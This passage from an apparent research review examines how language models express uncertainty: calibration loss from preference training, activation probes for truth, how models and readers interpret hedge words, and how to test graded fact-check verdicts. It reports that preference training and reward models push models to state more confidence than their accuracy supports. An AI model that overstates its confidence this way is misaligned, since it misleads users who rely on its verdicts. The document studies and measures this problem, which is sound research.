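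*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that errors like these occur because a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. For example, a model might say that a politician was born in the city where she made her career, because its training data link her strongly to that city. Internally, this kind of error looks much like a correct answer, and standard detectors miss it. Errors that don't draw on such links form separate clusters, which makes them easier to detect.

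### What preference training does to confidence

Part of the overconfidence comes from post-training. In the best-known early case, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a general pattern, in which post-training harms calibration even when it improves accuracy.

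Moon measured the effect at successive stages of training in four families of open models. He took the average probability each model gave its chosen option on 500 multiple-choice questions and subtracted the share it got right. This gap was 0.093 wider after the preference-training stage than after training on examples alone. The stages may differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that preference training widened the gap. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) is closer to a controlled test, because it trained Qwen3-4B in different ways on the same data. Training on examples produced well-calibrated confidence, while preference training and reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

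The mathematics of the preference method, direct preference optimisation, suggests why. For a preferred answer $a$ and a rejected answer $b$, the loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}-\ln\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives an answer during training, $\pi_0$ is the probability before training, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Suppose the model can't tell certain questions apart, and $a$ is right in 70% of them and $b$ in the other 30%. Training on examples moves the probability of $a$ towards 70%. The average preference loss is lowest when the part in square brackets equals $\ln(0.7/0.3)/\beta$. With $\beta=0.05$, the value in that experiment, this is about 17, which means the odds of $a$ over $b$ are more than 20 million times what they were before training. Real training stops long before that, but it still pushes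 the probability of an answer that is right 70% of the time towards 100%.

An overconfident model can still rank its answers correctly. Moon notes that the models Kadavath and colleagues studied looked badly calibrated after training on human feedback until the researchers adjusted a single number, the temperature. Kumaran and colleagues corrected GPT-4o in the same way. With two options, the correction divides the logarithm of the odds by the temperature, which was 4.1 for GPT-4o, so a raw probability of 99% becomes 75%. A corrected probability of 99% would require raw odds of about 150 million to one. The correction doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays the same.

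Other effects are harder to undo. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a theory called "preference collapse", in which training on human preferences makes a model neglect other answers that could be right. Models are also more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when a user offers the same answer. This is a problem for P(True), a method in which a model judges its own answers. A fact-checking system could present each draft verdict to the model as someone else's and check whether the model still agrees.

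### Looking for truth in the activations

If post-training distorts what a model says, its activations may be a better place to look for its uncertainty. The model computes its output from them, so they contain at least as much information as the output. For this reason, Liang and colleagues rank activations ahead of word probabilities, and word probabilities ahead of the meanings of answers, as places to measure uncertainty.

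To read activations, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple probe. It averages the activations for right answers to 50 questions and subtracts the average for wrong answers, which gives a direction $\delta$. A new answer with activations $h$ gets the score $\delta\cdot h$, which is higher the further $h$ lies in the direction of the right answers.

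On science questions, this separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69 for a small Qwen model, compared with 0.58 when using the probability of the answer's text. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, it raised the share of questions that Llama-3.1-8B got right from 29% to 80%.

But the directions for different tests were nearly at right angles to each other. In three small models, the direction from the science questions improved TruthfulQA scores by only 5 to 13 points, while a direction from TruthfulQA itself improved them by 38 to 45. The science direction lowered scores on a sentence-completion test by 11 to 27 points and didn't help with free-form answers. So each direction seems to capture what right answers look like on one kind of test. The paper's newer title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, suggests that its authors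 have become more sceptical. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), Orgad and colleagues had also found that truth probes transfer poorly between datasets.

Much of what probes find can also be obtained from the model's outputs. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60% of the probe signal across 14 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to the output signals raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06.

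A probe may also be measuring how hard a question is, which would be the same for every model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus* (2026), trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly. On standard tests, another model's activations worked about as well as the model's own. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. In *Knowing Without Naming*, probes on a model's own activations detected its failures with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.72, while the failure rate of five other models on the same question predicted those failures with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For a fact-checking company, asking several models may therefore work better than probing one, though models with similar training data will share some errors.

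### Probes with a third answer

Most probes for truth have only two outputs, true and false, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that such probes can't represent a claim the model has no information about. Suppose a model's internal state gives 1% support to "true", 19% to "false" and 80% to "neither". Without the third option, the first two are rescaled to add up to 100%, so "false" gets 0.19 / (0.01 + 0.19), or 95%, and a slight lean towards "false" looks like confidence.

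A two-way probe could give an unknown claim a 50% probability of being true, but nothing in its training makes it do so, because it is trained only on true and false examples. Even if it did, 50% could equally mean that the model has strong evidence on both sides or that the probe is bad.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained a probe to classify statements as true, false or neither, using 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. The probe reads the activations for every word of a statement, because the word that makes it true or false may not be the last. For "neither", they wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Two-way probes often confidently classified these as true or false, even with an added rule for rejecting unclear cases. The three-way probe did much better and transferred better to new subjects. The directions it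 found for "true" and "false" were not opposites, so a model's activations can move away from one without moving towards the other. Asking the models directly worked poorly, and Qwen-2.5-14B answered "false" too often.

The invented names are a weakness, because the probe may have learned to recognise strange words like "Staakess", which wouldn't help with a rumour about a well-known minister. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest testing it on events that happened after a model was trained. Claims like the one about Maduro's capture would be ideal, since all the names are familiar and only the event is new.

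A related experiment in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used real unanswerable questions, including some about documents that lacked the answer. It compared how strongly ten open models leaned towards answering and towards abstaining. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Parts of the network in the earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and later parts countered this too weakly. A small classifier that read these parts made the right decision 12 points more often than the models' own leaning did, so the models contained a useful signal that their leaning didn't fully reflect.

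*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses the three-way probe to compare how stable a model's beliefs are. A model may give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo less stable. To measure a belief's stability, the paper takes the other statements the model doesn't reject and calculates what share of them leave the belief above a threshold when the probe is applied to the belief and the statement together.

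Researchers tested 12 models with up to 72 billion parameters on three subjects. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more when a user repeatedly challenged the model, even among beliefs matched by probability. Similarly, someone might put the chance of heads at 50% both for a coin nobody has tossed and for one tossed 1,000 times, but new tosses would change the first estimate more. The researchers measured stability only for claims that the models accept as true. Measuring it for rejected claims might help to separate "definitely false" from "probably false".

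### Is the signal hidden or missing?

Optimists think that models contain a more accurate signal of what is true than their answers show, and that better methods will extract it. *Correctness Is a Direction* argued this, and *Revealing economic facts* (2025) provides some of the best evidence for it. A simple linear model, trained on a language model's activations and a few dozen known values, often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's own answers did. The advantage was clearest for less common statistics, where pessimists would expect the least advantage. But the linear model may have estimated a region's figures from other information about the region in the language model's activations, which is different from detecting whether a particular answer is true.

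Yona and colleagues conjecture that the information needed to separate truth from error is often missing from the activations too. They cite evidence that probes transfer poorly and an experiment in training models to confess. The models learned to admit deliberate rule-breaking but not hallucinations. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model can't report an error if it doesn't represent that error internally.

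The pessimists must be right about some facts. If a model has never seen someone's birthday, no reading method can find whether 3 July is correct. At most, a probe can show that the model is guessing. For facts that appear thousands of times in training, the model's ordinary output is usually good enough. The disagreement is about facts that a model has seen only a few times.

An experiment could settle much of this question. Researchers would plant invented facts about people with ordinary names in a model's training data, some once, some ten times and some a hundred times. They would train probes on some subjects and test them on others. They would also need a second model that had never seen the planted facts, to check that the probes weren't just detecting hard questions. If output probabilities separated right from wrong answers on the rarest facts with an AUROC of 0.75 and a probe reached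 0.95, the optimists would be right that the model holds a hidden signal, one that its output probabilities miss. If every kind of probe levelled off near 0.75, however many labelled examples it had, the conjecture of Yona and colleagues would look much stronger, although a better method could still turn up.

The same experiment should include questions about facts that the researchers never planted. A probe that reliably identified these questions would be useful whichever side was right, because a chatbot could use it to label such claims "unresolved" instead of false.

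## Do models and readers give uncertainty words the same meaning, and do the words help?

People see a model's words, not its internal confidence, and those words don't have to follow ordinary usage. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when its confidence was 90%, a company could discover this and publish a translation. But a translation works only if the model uses each word for roughly the same level of confidence every time.

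### What a model's own hedges stand for

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such regularity in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They asked for short answers with at most one hedge per sentence. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by the agreement among repeated answers. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences that contained a given hedge $w$, and they call the result the hedge's marker internal confidence:

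$$\text{MIC}_w=\frac{1}{S_w}\sum_{s\,\ni\, w}\text{conf}(s)$$

$S_w$ is the number of sentences with that hedge. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences, and its confidence in them is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the value for "I think" is the average, 0.7. Sentences without a hedge get their own average.

Liu and Cohan calculated these averages on one part of each question set and compared them with the confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the confidence in a new sentence differed from the average for its hedge by 0.11 when the questions came from the same set and by 0.26 when they came from another. The last two columns of the table give the standard deviation of the hedges' values as a share of their average.

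| Model | Error on the same question set | Error on other sets | Spread of different hedges within a set | Spread of one hedge across sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 8% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 16% | 18% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 22% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 17% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 29% | 40% |

In 12 of the 13 models, the confidence that a single hedge stood for varied more between question sets than it did between different hedges within a set. A reader judging how sure GPT-5 is might therefore learn as much from the type of question as from the hedge. Difficulty seems to be part of the reason. For about half the models, the confidence behind a hedge correlated with the model's accuracy on the question set at above 0.6, so "probably" stood for more confidence on easy sets than on hard ones.

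Gemini-3.1-Pro has the smallest errors, but mainly because its hedges hardly differ from each other, so readers learn little from them. On most question sets, the models' confidence in individual sentences spanned the full range from 0 to 1, so they did have different levels of confidence to express.

The order of the hedges varied less across question sets than their values did. For 11 of the 13 models, the correlation between the rankings on different question sets was 0.68 or higher. But much of this consistency came from the sentences with no hedge, which held a stable place in the ranking. Without them, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, although it stayed at about 0.78 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. So whether a model hedges is usually informative, but which hedge it uses is much less so.

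Larger models seem to have a few distinct levels. When Liu and Cohan plotted the values of all the hedges each model used, the plots for smaller models tended to have one dominant peak, while those for larger models had several peaks of similar height within a narrow range.

GPT-5's hedges are too inaccurate for a ten-level scale of words. Each level would cover ten percentage points, but the hedges are off by 11 points on familiar questions and 26 on unfamiliar ones. A typical hedge would therefore be one level off on familiar questions and two or three off on unfamiliar ones. With four levels of 25 points each, most hedges on familiar questions would fall in the right level or the next one, but the typical error on unfamiliar questions would still be a full level. A model's own choice of words can therefore support about three or four levels at most, and only on kinds of question that someone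 has tested. Even then, the words are too imprecise to separate a 1% chance from a 10% chance.

Better prompts may not help. *MetaFaith* raised faithfulness scores with its prompts, but Liu and Cohan found that a similar prompt made the hedges less distinct. Their spread within a question set fell from 22% to 15% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 29% to 13% for Llama-3.1-8B. This adds to the suspicion that some of the improvement in *MetaFaith* came from models using similar, middling hedges for everything.

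### Defining a word and using it

Models are much better at saying what the words mean. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions describes, from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the answers with a synthesis of 20 older studies in which people had done the same. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people and gave nearly the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at 51% and people at 37%. The human average is misleading, because some people take "possible" to mean almost no chance and others take it to mean about even.

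In a second test, the researchers gave each model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked it to describe that probability in a word or short phrase. In a separate query, they asked the model to turn its phrase back into a number. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average.

| Model | Average error after the round trip |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 points |
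| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 points |

A model with few phrases must use each one for a range of numbers, so some error is unavoidable. With $k$ evenly spaced values, the smallest possible average error is $25/k$ points. GPT-5.4 used nine values, so its smallest possible error was 2.8 points, and its actual error was 5.0.

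Both studies tested GPT-5. It can convert a number to a phrase and back with an error of less than 5 points, but when it hedges its own answers, its confidence differs from the hedge's usual value by 11 to 26 points. Although the measures differ and the figures aren't strictly comparable, the gap suggests that GPT-5 interprets the words correctly but has trouble applying them to its own answers. A developer could avoid this problem by having the model state a number and using software to choose the word.

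Developers should not rely on a small model to translate uncertainty words into probabilities. GPT-5.4 nano did worse than answering 50 every time would have, and Mistral-7B's results were indistinguishable from chance. Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent but caused some strange failures. GPT-OSS-20B once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how likely someone was to type the prompt.

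### Words on the false side

Most of the models took "unlikely" and "improbable" to mean a higher probability than people do. People's average values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' add up to about 96, so the models place the two words an average of five or six points higher. For "probable" and "improbable", the sums are 84 for people and 91 for the models.

Readers will therefore take a model's "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than the model uses the word for. This is the dangerous direction for fact-checking, because it moves "probably false" towards "definitely false". Petridis and colleagues also found signs that the shift is larger for negative words than for positive ones, by 2.1 points on average, but they call this only suggestive. The human figures come from studies done long before chatbots existed, and usage may have changed since.

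Tang, Shen and Kejriwal found bigger differences in an earlier comparison, published in *npj Complexity*. They tested 17 phrases on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama models and ERNIE-4.0, all now outdated. Ballon writes in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an account from the researchers' university, that the models differed significantly from people on 13 of the phrases. People took "likely" to mean a probability of about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it near four-fifths. Models and people mostly agreed on extreme phrases, including "almost no chance". The older GPT-3.5 was sometimes closer to people than GPT-4 was. In an article that Stuff republished, Kejriwal adds that the models' estimates often changed when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English.

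Ballon imagines a doctor who writes that serious side effects of a vaccine are "unlikely", meaning 1% or 2%. An AI assistant rewrites this as "infrequent" but with "a meaningful risk", and the patient hesitates. But the doctor's own word was a poor choice. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several studies of how people interpret such phrases into a list of 115, with an average of 336 ratings for each. The list puts "unlikely" at 20%, so the typical patient would have overestimated the risk at least tenfold even from the doctor's original wording.

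The list can also be used to compare two ways of wording a verdict. If people take "likely" to mean a 65.5% chance, then "likely false" should mean a claim has a 34.5% chance of being true. "Unlikely to be true" means it has only a 20% chance.

| Verdict about falsity | Implied chance that the claim is true | Verdict about truth | Implied chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely false | 35% | Unlikely | 20% |
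| Very likely false | 15% | Very unlikely | 12% |
| Almost certainly false | 8% | Almost impossible | 8% |
| Definitely false | 1% | Impossible | 0% |

The left side assumes that people subtract from 100%, and the last row assumes that they read "definitely" like "definite", which the list puts at 99%. None of the studies asked people about verdicts on claims, so these figures need testing before anyone relies on them. If they hold, a chatbot shouldn't treat "probably false" and "unlikely" as interchangeable, and "definitely false" would be one of very few phrases strong enough for a claim with at most a 1% chance of being true. "Almost impossible" and "highly improbable" would be too weak for such a claim, because people put them at 8% and 5%.

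People also read a probability into phrases that express not knowing. They put "uncertain" at 36%, "not sure" at 42% and "inconclusive" at 43%. A chatbot that says it is "uncertain" whether a rumour is true may lead people to think the rumour is probably false, even if the chatbot has found nothing either way. "I found no reports about this" at least doesn't sound like an estimate.

Duan and colleagues also worked out what uncertainty phrases mean when GPT-4o uses them. They asked the model to include these phrases in its answers, then gave each phrase the value that best predicted whether the answer was right, while keeping the values of similar phrases close together. On science questions, "very likely" got 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people. "Almost certain" got 0.677 and "likely" got 0.

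A value of 0 for "likely" would literally mean that GPT-4o was always wrong when it used the word, which is hard to believe. All the values in the published comparison are multiples of 1/31, which suggests that they are positions in a ranking, not measured accuracies. Still, "I think" ranks above "almost certain", which is evidence that GPT-4o used the phrases differently from people. The fitted values were also more useful than people's readings of the phrases for spotting errors. On one set of school mathematics problems, people's readings gave an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than chance, and the fitted values raised it to about 0.6.

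### When the model has its own opinion

A fact-checking model also has to read other people's hedges, such as "officials think an attack is unlikely", and its own beliefs can distort how it reads them. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed people and ten models sentences in which a named speaker calls something "likely", "doubtful" and so on, and asked how probable the speaker thought it was. Some sentences were about things nobody could check, such as whether someone's boss has two pets, and others were about general knowledge, such as the capital of Peru.

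Seven of the ten models interpreted the 14 phrases much as people did. But prior knowledge about whether a statement was true affected the models' answers far more than it affected people's. Models gave the same phrase a higher number when they judged the statement to be true. In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages with the same structure, both reporting that scientists thought something "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" the claim about human activity and climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism.

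Like the softened summaries described earlier, this habit does harm when the report is true and the model's knowledge is out of date, even though many people would welcome the weaker headline about vaccines. The model could also count its own doubt twice, by reading the source's hedge as expressing less confidence than it does and then lowering its verdict because the claim seems implausible. Petridis and colleagues tested their newer models on the words alone, not in statements, so their results don't show whether those models still have this bias.

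*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) inserted "possibly" or "certainly" into factual statements, as in "Balach Marri certainly died in Afghanistan", and measured how models' confidence changed. The smaller models hardly responded to these words, while larger ones, with up to 12 billion parameters, began to.

### Other languages and other speakers

Almost all of this research is about English. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had GPT-5 mini write hedged answers in seven languages. Native speakers then gave the lowest and highest confidence that each answer might express. The ranges were wide, averaging 39% to 61% for English and 39% to 68% for Hindi.

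The models' average for "unlikely" is only five or six points higher than people's, while an English speaker's range for a single answer is 23 points wide on average. Many readers would therefore misunderstand even a model that matched the human average.

Ratings differed most between languages at the extremes, where fact-checkers most need precision. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values than most others to the least certain answers, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most certain ones. A literal translation of "definitely false" may therefore be too weak in one language or too strong in another. But only seven to ten people rated each answer, and the hedges weren't exact translations of each other, so some of the differences may come from GPT-5 mini's wording. Terranova and colleagues also excluded raters who gave very low values to confident answers or very high values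 to doubtful ones, which removes careless raters but could also hide real disagreement.

They then tested open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Output probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, then hedges, and lastly stated percentages. So for small models without special training, choosing the word from a stated percentage could make calibration worse. The models were best calibrated in English, although the lead over French wasn't statistically significant.

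### What readers do with a hedge

The first studies of readers used models that are now a few years old. In 2024, Kim and colleagues had people answer medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated how accurate models were, and that longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even though the answers were no better. When the wording reflected the model's actual confidence, people's estimates were closer to its true accuracy.

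DeVerna and colleagues (2024) found that hedging can also mislead people. They showed people political headlines with verdicts from ChatGPT, which correctly identified 90% of the false headlines. Overall, the verdicts didn't make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them.

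That reaction may be reasonable. Suppose a checker answers "unsure" for 30% of true headlines and 10% of false ones, and calls most of the false ones false. If a headline starts at even odds, an "unsure" verdict raises its chance of being true to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. People may reason the same way without doing the arithmetic, assuming that the checker would have caught a false story. An "unsure" verdict therefore needs an explanation, such as "I found no reports either way, and I would not expect any yet," which gives people less reason to take a failed search as evidence that the story is true.

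The largest recent experiment suggests that labels have little effect. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users and an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person in the experiment saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. Half the versions of these answers were wrong. One said to water the plant every day, and another gave drug doses several times the correct amount.

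Some people saw no indicator, and others saw source icons. The rest saw high or low confidence shown as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence next to the source icons. People then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

| What people saw | Average rating of accuracy |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |
| Right answer | 3.77 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 |

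The lower two rows cover the same people as the upper two. Changing the stated confidence from high to low lowered the rating by 0.15 points, about 4% of the scale's length, and the effect didn't differ reliably between the four formats. In the percentage format, this change lowered the chatbot's stated confidence by 55 percentage points.

Hedges may be able to do more than this result suggests, because people only rated a screenshot, whereas Kim's participants used the answers to make decisions. Readers were also right to ignore one of the low-confidence sentences, which warned of possible "disagreement in the math world" about a textbook physics formula. However, the result won't go out of date just because models improve, since it concerns how people react to a label.

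Judging by the interviews, the effect may also have been weak because people don't agree on what "confidence" means. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others took it for the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings in the same interview. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, yet in the experiment percentages got the lowest ratings for trust. Lower trust wasn't necessarily bad, since half the answers were wrong.

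A chatbot could avoid some of this confusion by explaining the number in a sentence, such as "about one in five claims that I rate this way turn out to be true". It would have to do so unprompted, because asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways that people in the survey checked answers. They more often searched online or looked at the sources.

### The pull towards confident answers

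A common objection to hedging is that people prefer confident answers, so an honest chatbot will lose customers to a bolder one. The experiment gives this some support. Before people knew whether an answer was right, they generally rated both the answer and the chatbot more favourably when the chatbot expressed high confidence.

The preference was small, but training can magnify it. From the average ratings and their spread, we can estimate that a person comparing a high-confidence answer with a low-confidence one would rate the confident one higher about 55% of the time. In the preference loss described in the previous section, with $\beta$ at 0.05, the lowest loss then comes from multiplying the odds of the confident wording by

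$$\exp\left(\frac{\ln(0.55/0.45)}{0.05}\right)\approx 55$$

Real training stops well before that point, and these people each rated a single answer instead of comparing two. But the calculation shows how a slight preference among raters could become a strong habit in a model. Terranova and colleagues cite earlier evidence, from 2023, that reward models do favour high confidence. (A reward model is trained on people's preferences and then scores answers in their place.)

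The objection looks weaker once people learn whether the answer was right. People in the experiment were told this after rating the answer. Their trust rose by 0.45 points on average if it was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong, and the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be safer, because a wrong answer given with high confidence reduces trust more than a right answer given with low confidence. Part of the larger fall may be because people shown high confidence trusted the answer more to begin with.

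The timing of ratings therefore matters for developers. People who rate an answer before knowing the truth can reward only how convincing it sounds, while those who rate it afterwards can reward it for being right and punish a confident error more than a hedged one. Collecting ratings later takes more work, but it is often possible for news. A company could save its chatbot's verdicts on today's rumours and ask people to rate them a month later, when many have been settled.

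People also say that they want to know when a chatbot is unsure. In the survey, 79% called this important for medical advice, 77% for legal matters and 59% for everyday questions. These answers may not predict which chatbot people choose. Human judges preferred the hedges written by the system of Liu, Caciularu and colleagues to other ways of expressing uncertainty, but they didn't compare them with plain confident answers, so their preference doesn't show whether people would choose a chatbot that hedges.

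Hedging only the doubtful parts of an answer meets the objection better. For example, a model asked about the raid on Venezuela could write, "US forces captured Maduro on 3 January. I'm less sure how many people died, because the reports differ." The main point stays as firm as the evidence allows, and the reader knows which detail to check. One interviewee similarly suggested putting the doubtful parts in bold and asking the reader to fact-check them.

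Warren and colleagues didn't test this, and the earlier studies they review had mixed results. In one, highlighting parts of an answer according to how factual they were made the answer easier to check and increased trust. In another, highlighting the uncertain parts made people less likely to accept wrong answers but also more likely to reject right ones. That drawback probably depends on how accurately the highlighting identifies errors. If a model marks many correct details as doubtful, people who avoid those details will lose good information.

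The approach also works only when an answer has more than one part. A rumour that a minister will resign tonight is a single doubtful claim with no firm detail to state separately, so the hedge has to apply to the whole verdict. The chatbot can still show the evidence behind the hedge. When people in the experiment rated how well the chatbot helped them judge an answer's accuracy, source icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed scored highest, averaging 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for the speech bubble that gave only a confidence level.

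## Can a graded verdict be checked, and how do chatbots do on current claims?

Suppose a chatbot gives a rumour an 80% chance of being false and calls it "probably false", but the rumour turns out to be true. The verdict may still have been sound, because one in five such rumours should be true. One case is not enough to tell, so testers need many claims with the same verdict and the correct answer for each.

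### How many claims a test needs

"Definitely false" promises at most 1 error in 100. If the real error rate is $e$ and the claims are independent, the chance that $n$ such verdicts contain no error is $(1-e)^n$. For 95% confidence, testers look for the error rate at which a clean run that long would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-e)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad e\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

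| Verdicts without an error | The real error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If one of the claims turns out to be true, the test needs about 475 claims instead of 300 to support the same promise. If two do, it needs about 630.

A good model can easily fail such a test. If its real error rate is 0.5%, half the promised maximum, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 claims without an error. At 0.1%, it has a 74% chance. A larger test that tolerates a few errors fails fewer good models, but it takes more work.

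"Probably false" is easier to check because it covers a wide range, from 1% to 40% on the five-level scale used earlier. If 20 out of 100 such claims turn out to be true, the long-run share is probably between 13% and 29%, well inside that range. A hundred claims are enough to check the label, but too few to show whether a stated probability of 20% should have been 15%.

### How a good average can hide a fault

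A chatbot might say "definitely false" about 900 old hoaxes and be right every time, but say it about 100 claims from that week's news and be wrong about 10. Its overall error rate is exactly 1%, as promised, but one in ten of its "definitely false" verdicts on the news is wrong. Testers can find this problem by reporting the two groups separately, but they then need 300 claims for each group.

The share of true claims in the test matters just as much. Fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look doubtful. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* draws on 214,646 claims from 236 fact-checking organisations, which had rated 76.3% of them false and 4.3% true. A model tested on a collection like that can look reliable by rejecting nearly every claim.

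*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used a GPT model to estimate how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were. The model correctly classified 92% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false, but only 52% of those rated true or mostly true. Because false claims outnumbered true ones by almost ten to one, only about 5% of the claims it classed as false had been rated true or mostly true. With equal numbers of each, that share would have been about 34%.

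A test made up entirely of false claims can't detect whether a chatbot rejects true ones, because a chatbot that answered "false" to everything would get full marks. Rejecting a true claim is the error that "definitely false" is supposed to rule out.

Testers also learn less from thirty claims about one event than from thirty claims about different events, because a model with the wrong idea about an event may get every claim about it wrong. A standard correction divides the number of claims by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of claims per event and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on the same event. With 240 claims about eight events and a correlation of 0.1, the test provides about as much information as 62 independent claims. If the model made no errors, the test would show only that its error rate is below about 5%.

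### What counts as the correct answer

PolitiFact's large archive of claims, each given one of six ratings, is the obvious source of graded answers. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models could predict these ratings. The models, which could also answer "not enough information", are now old and include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The standard models got F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3, averaged over the six ratings. Reasoning hardly helped, and web search helped moderately.

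When the researchers added summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the models mostly had to find the right summary and copy the rating. Looking up existing verdicts is a sensible way to build a fact-checking product, since many rumours are old ones that someone has already checked, but the higher score is poor evidence that a model can grade a new claim.

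The scoring also leaves out most of what matters for uncertainty. When the correct rating is "mostly false", an answer of "false" counts as a full error, just as "true" does. DeVerna and colleagues excluded "not enough information" from the scores because PolitiFact has no such rating, so a model got no credit for giving that answer when it was appropriate.

The GPT model that rated misleadingness put PolitiFact's categories in the right order. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average was 0.66 for true claims, 0.76 for mostly true, 0.87 for mostly false and 0.92 for false. The last two averages are so close that the score would often fail to separate mostly false claims from false ones, and on average the model rated even true claims as more misleading than not. A second set of estimates in the same work spread the categories further apart, from 0.37 for true claims to 0.77 for mostly false and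 0.90 for false.

Even perfect agreement with PolitiFact would show only that a model grades as PolitiFact does. PolitiFact rates how much of a statement is accurate, not how likely it is to be true, so its ratings can't serve as the correct answer for a verdict about likelihood. Fact-checkers also disagree with each other. In 2018 the political scientist Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in between, where a graded verdict would be most useful. Other organisations use different scales, so the October 2026 playbook study had to merge "false", "misleading" and "mostly false" into one category to combine its 236 sources.

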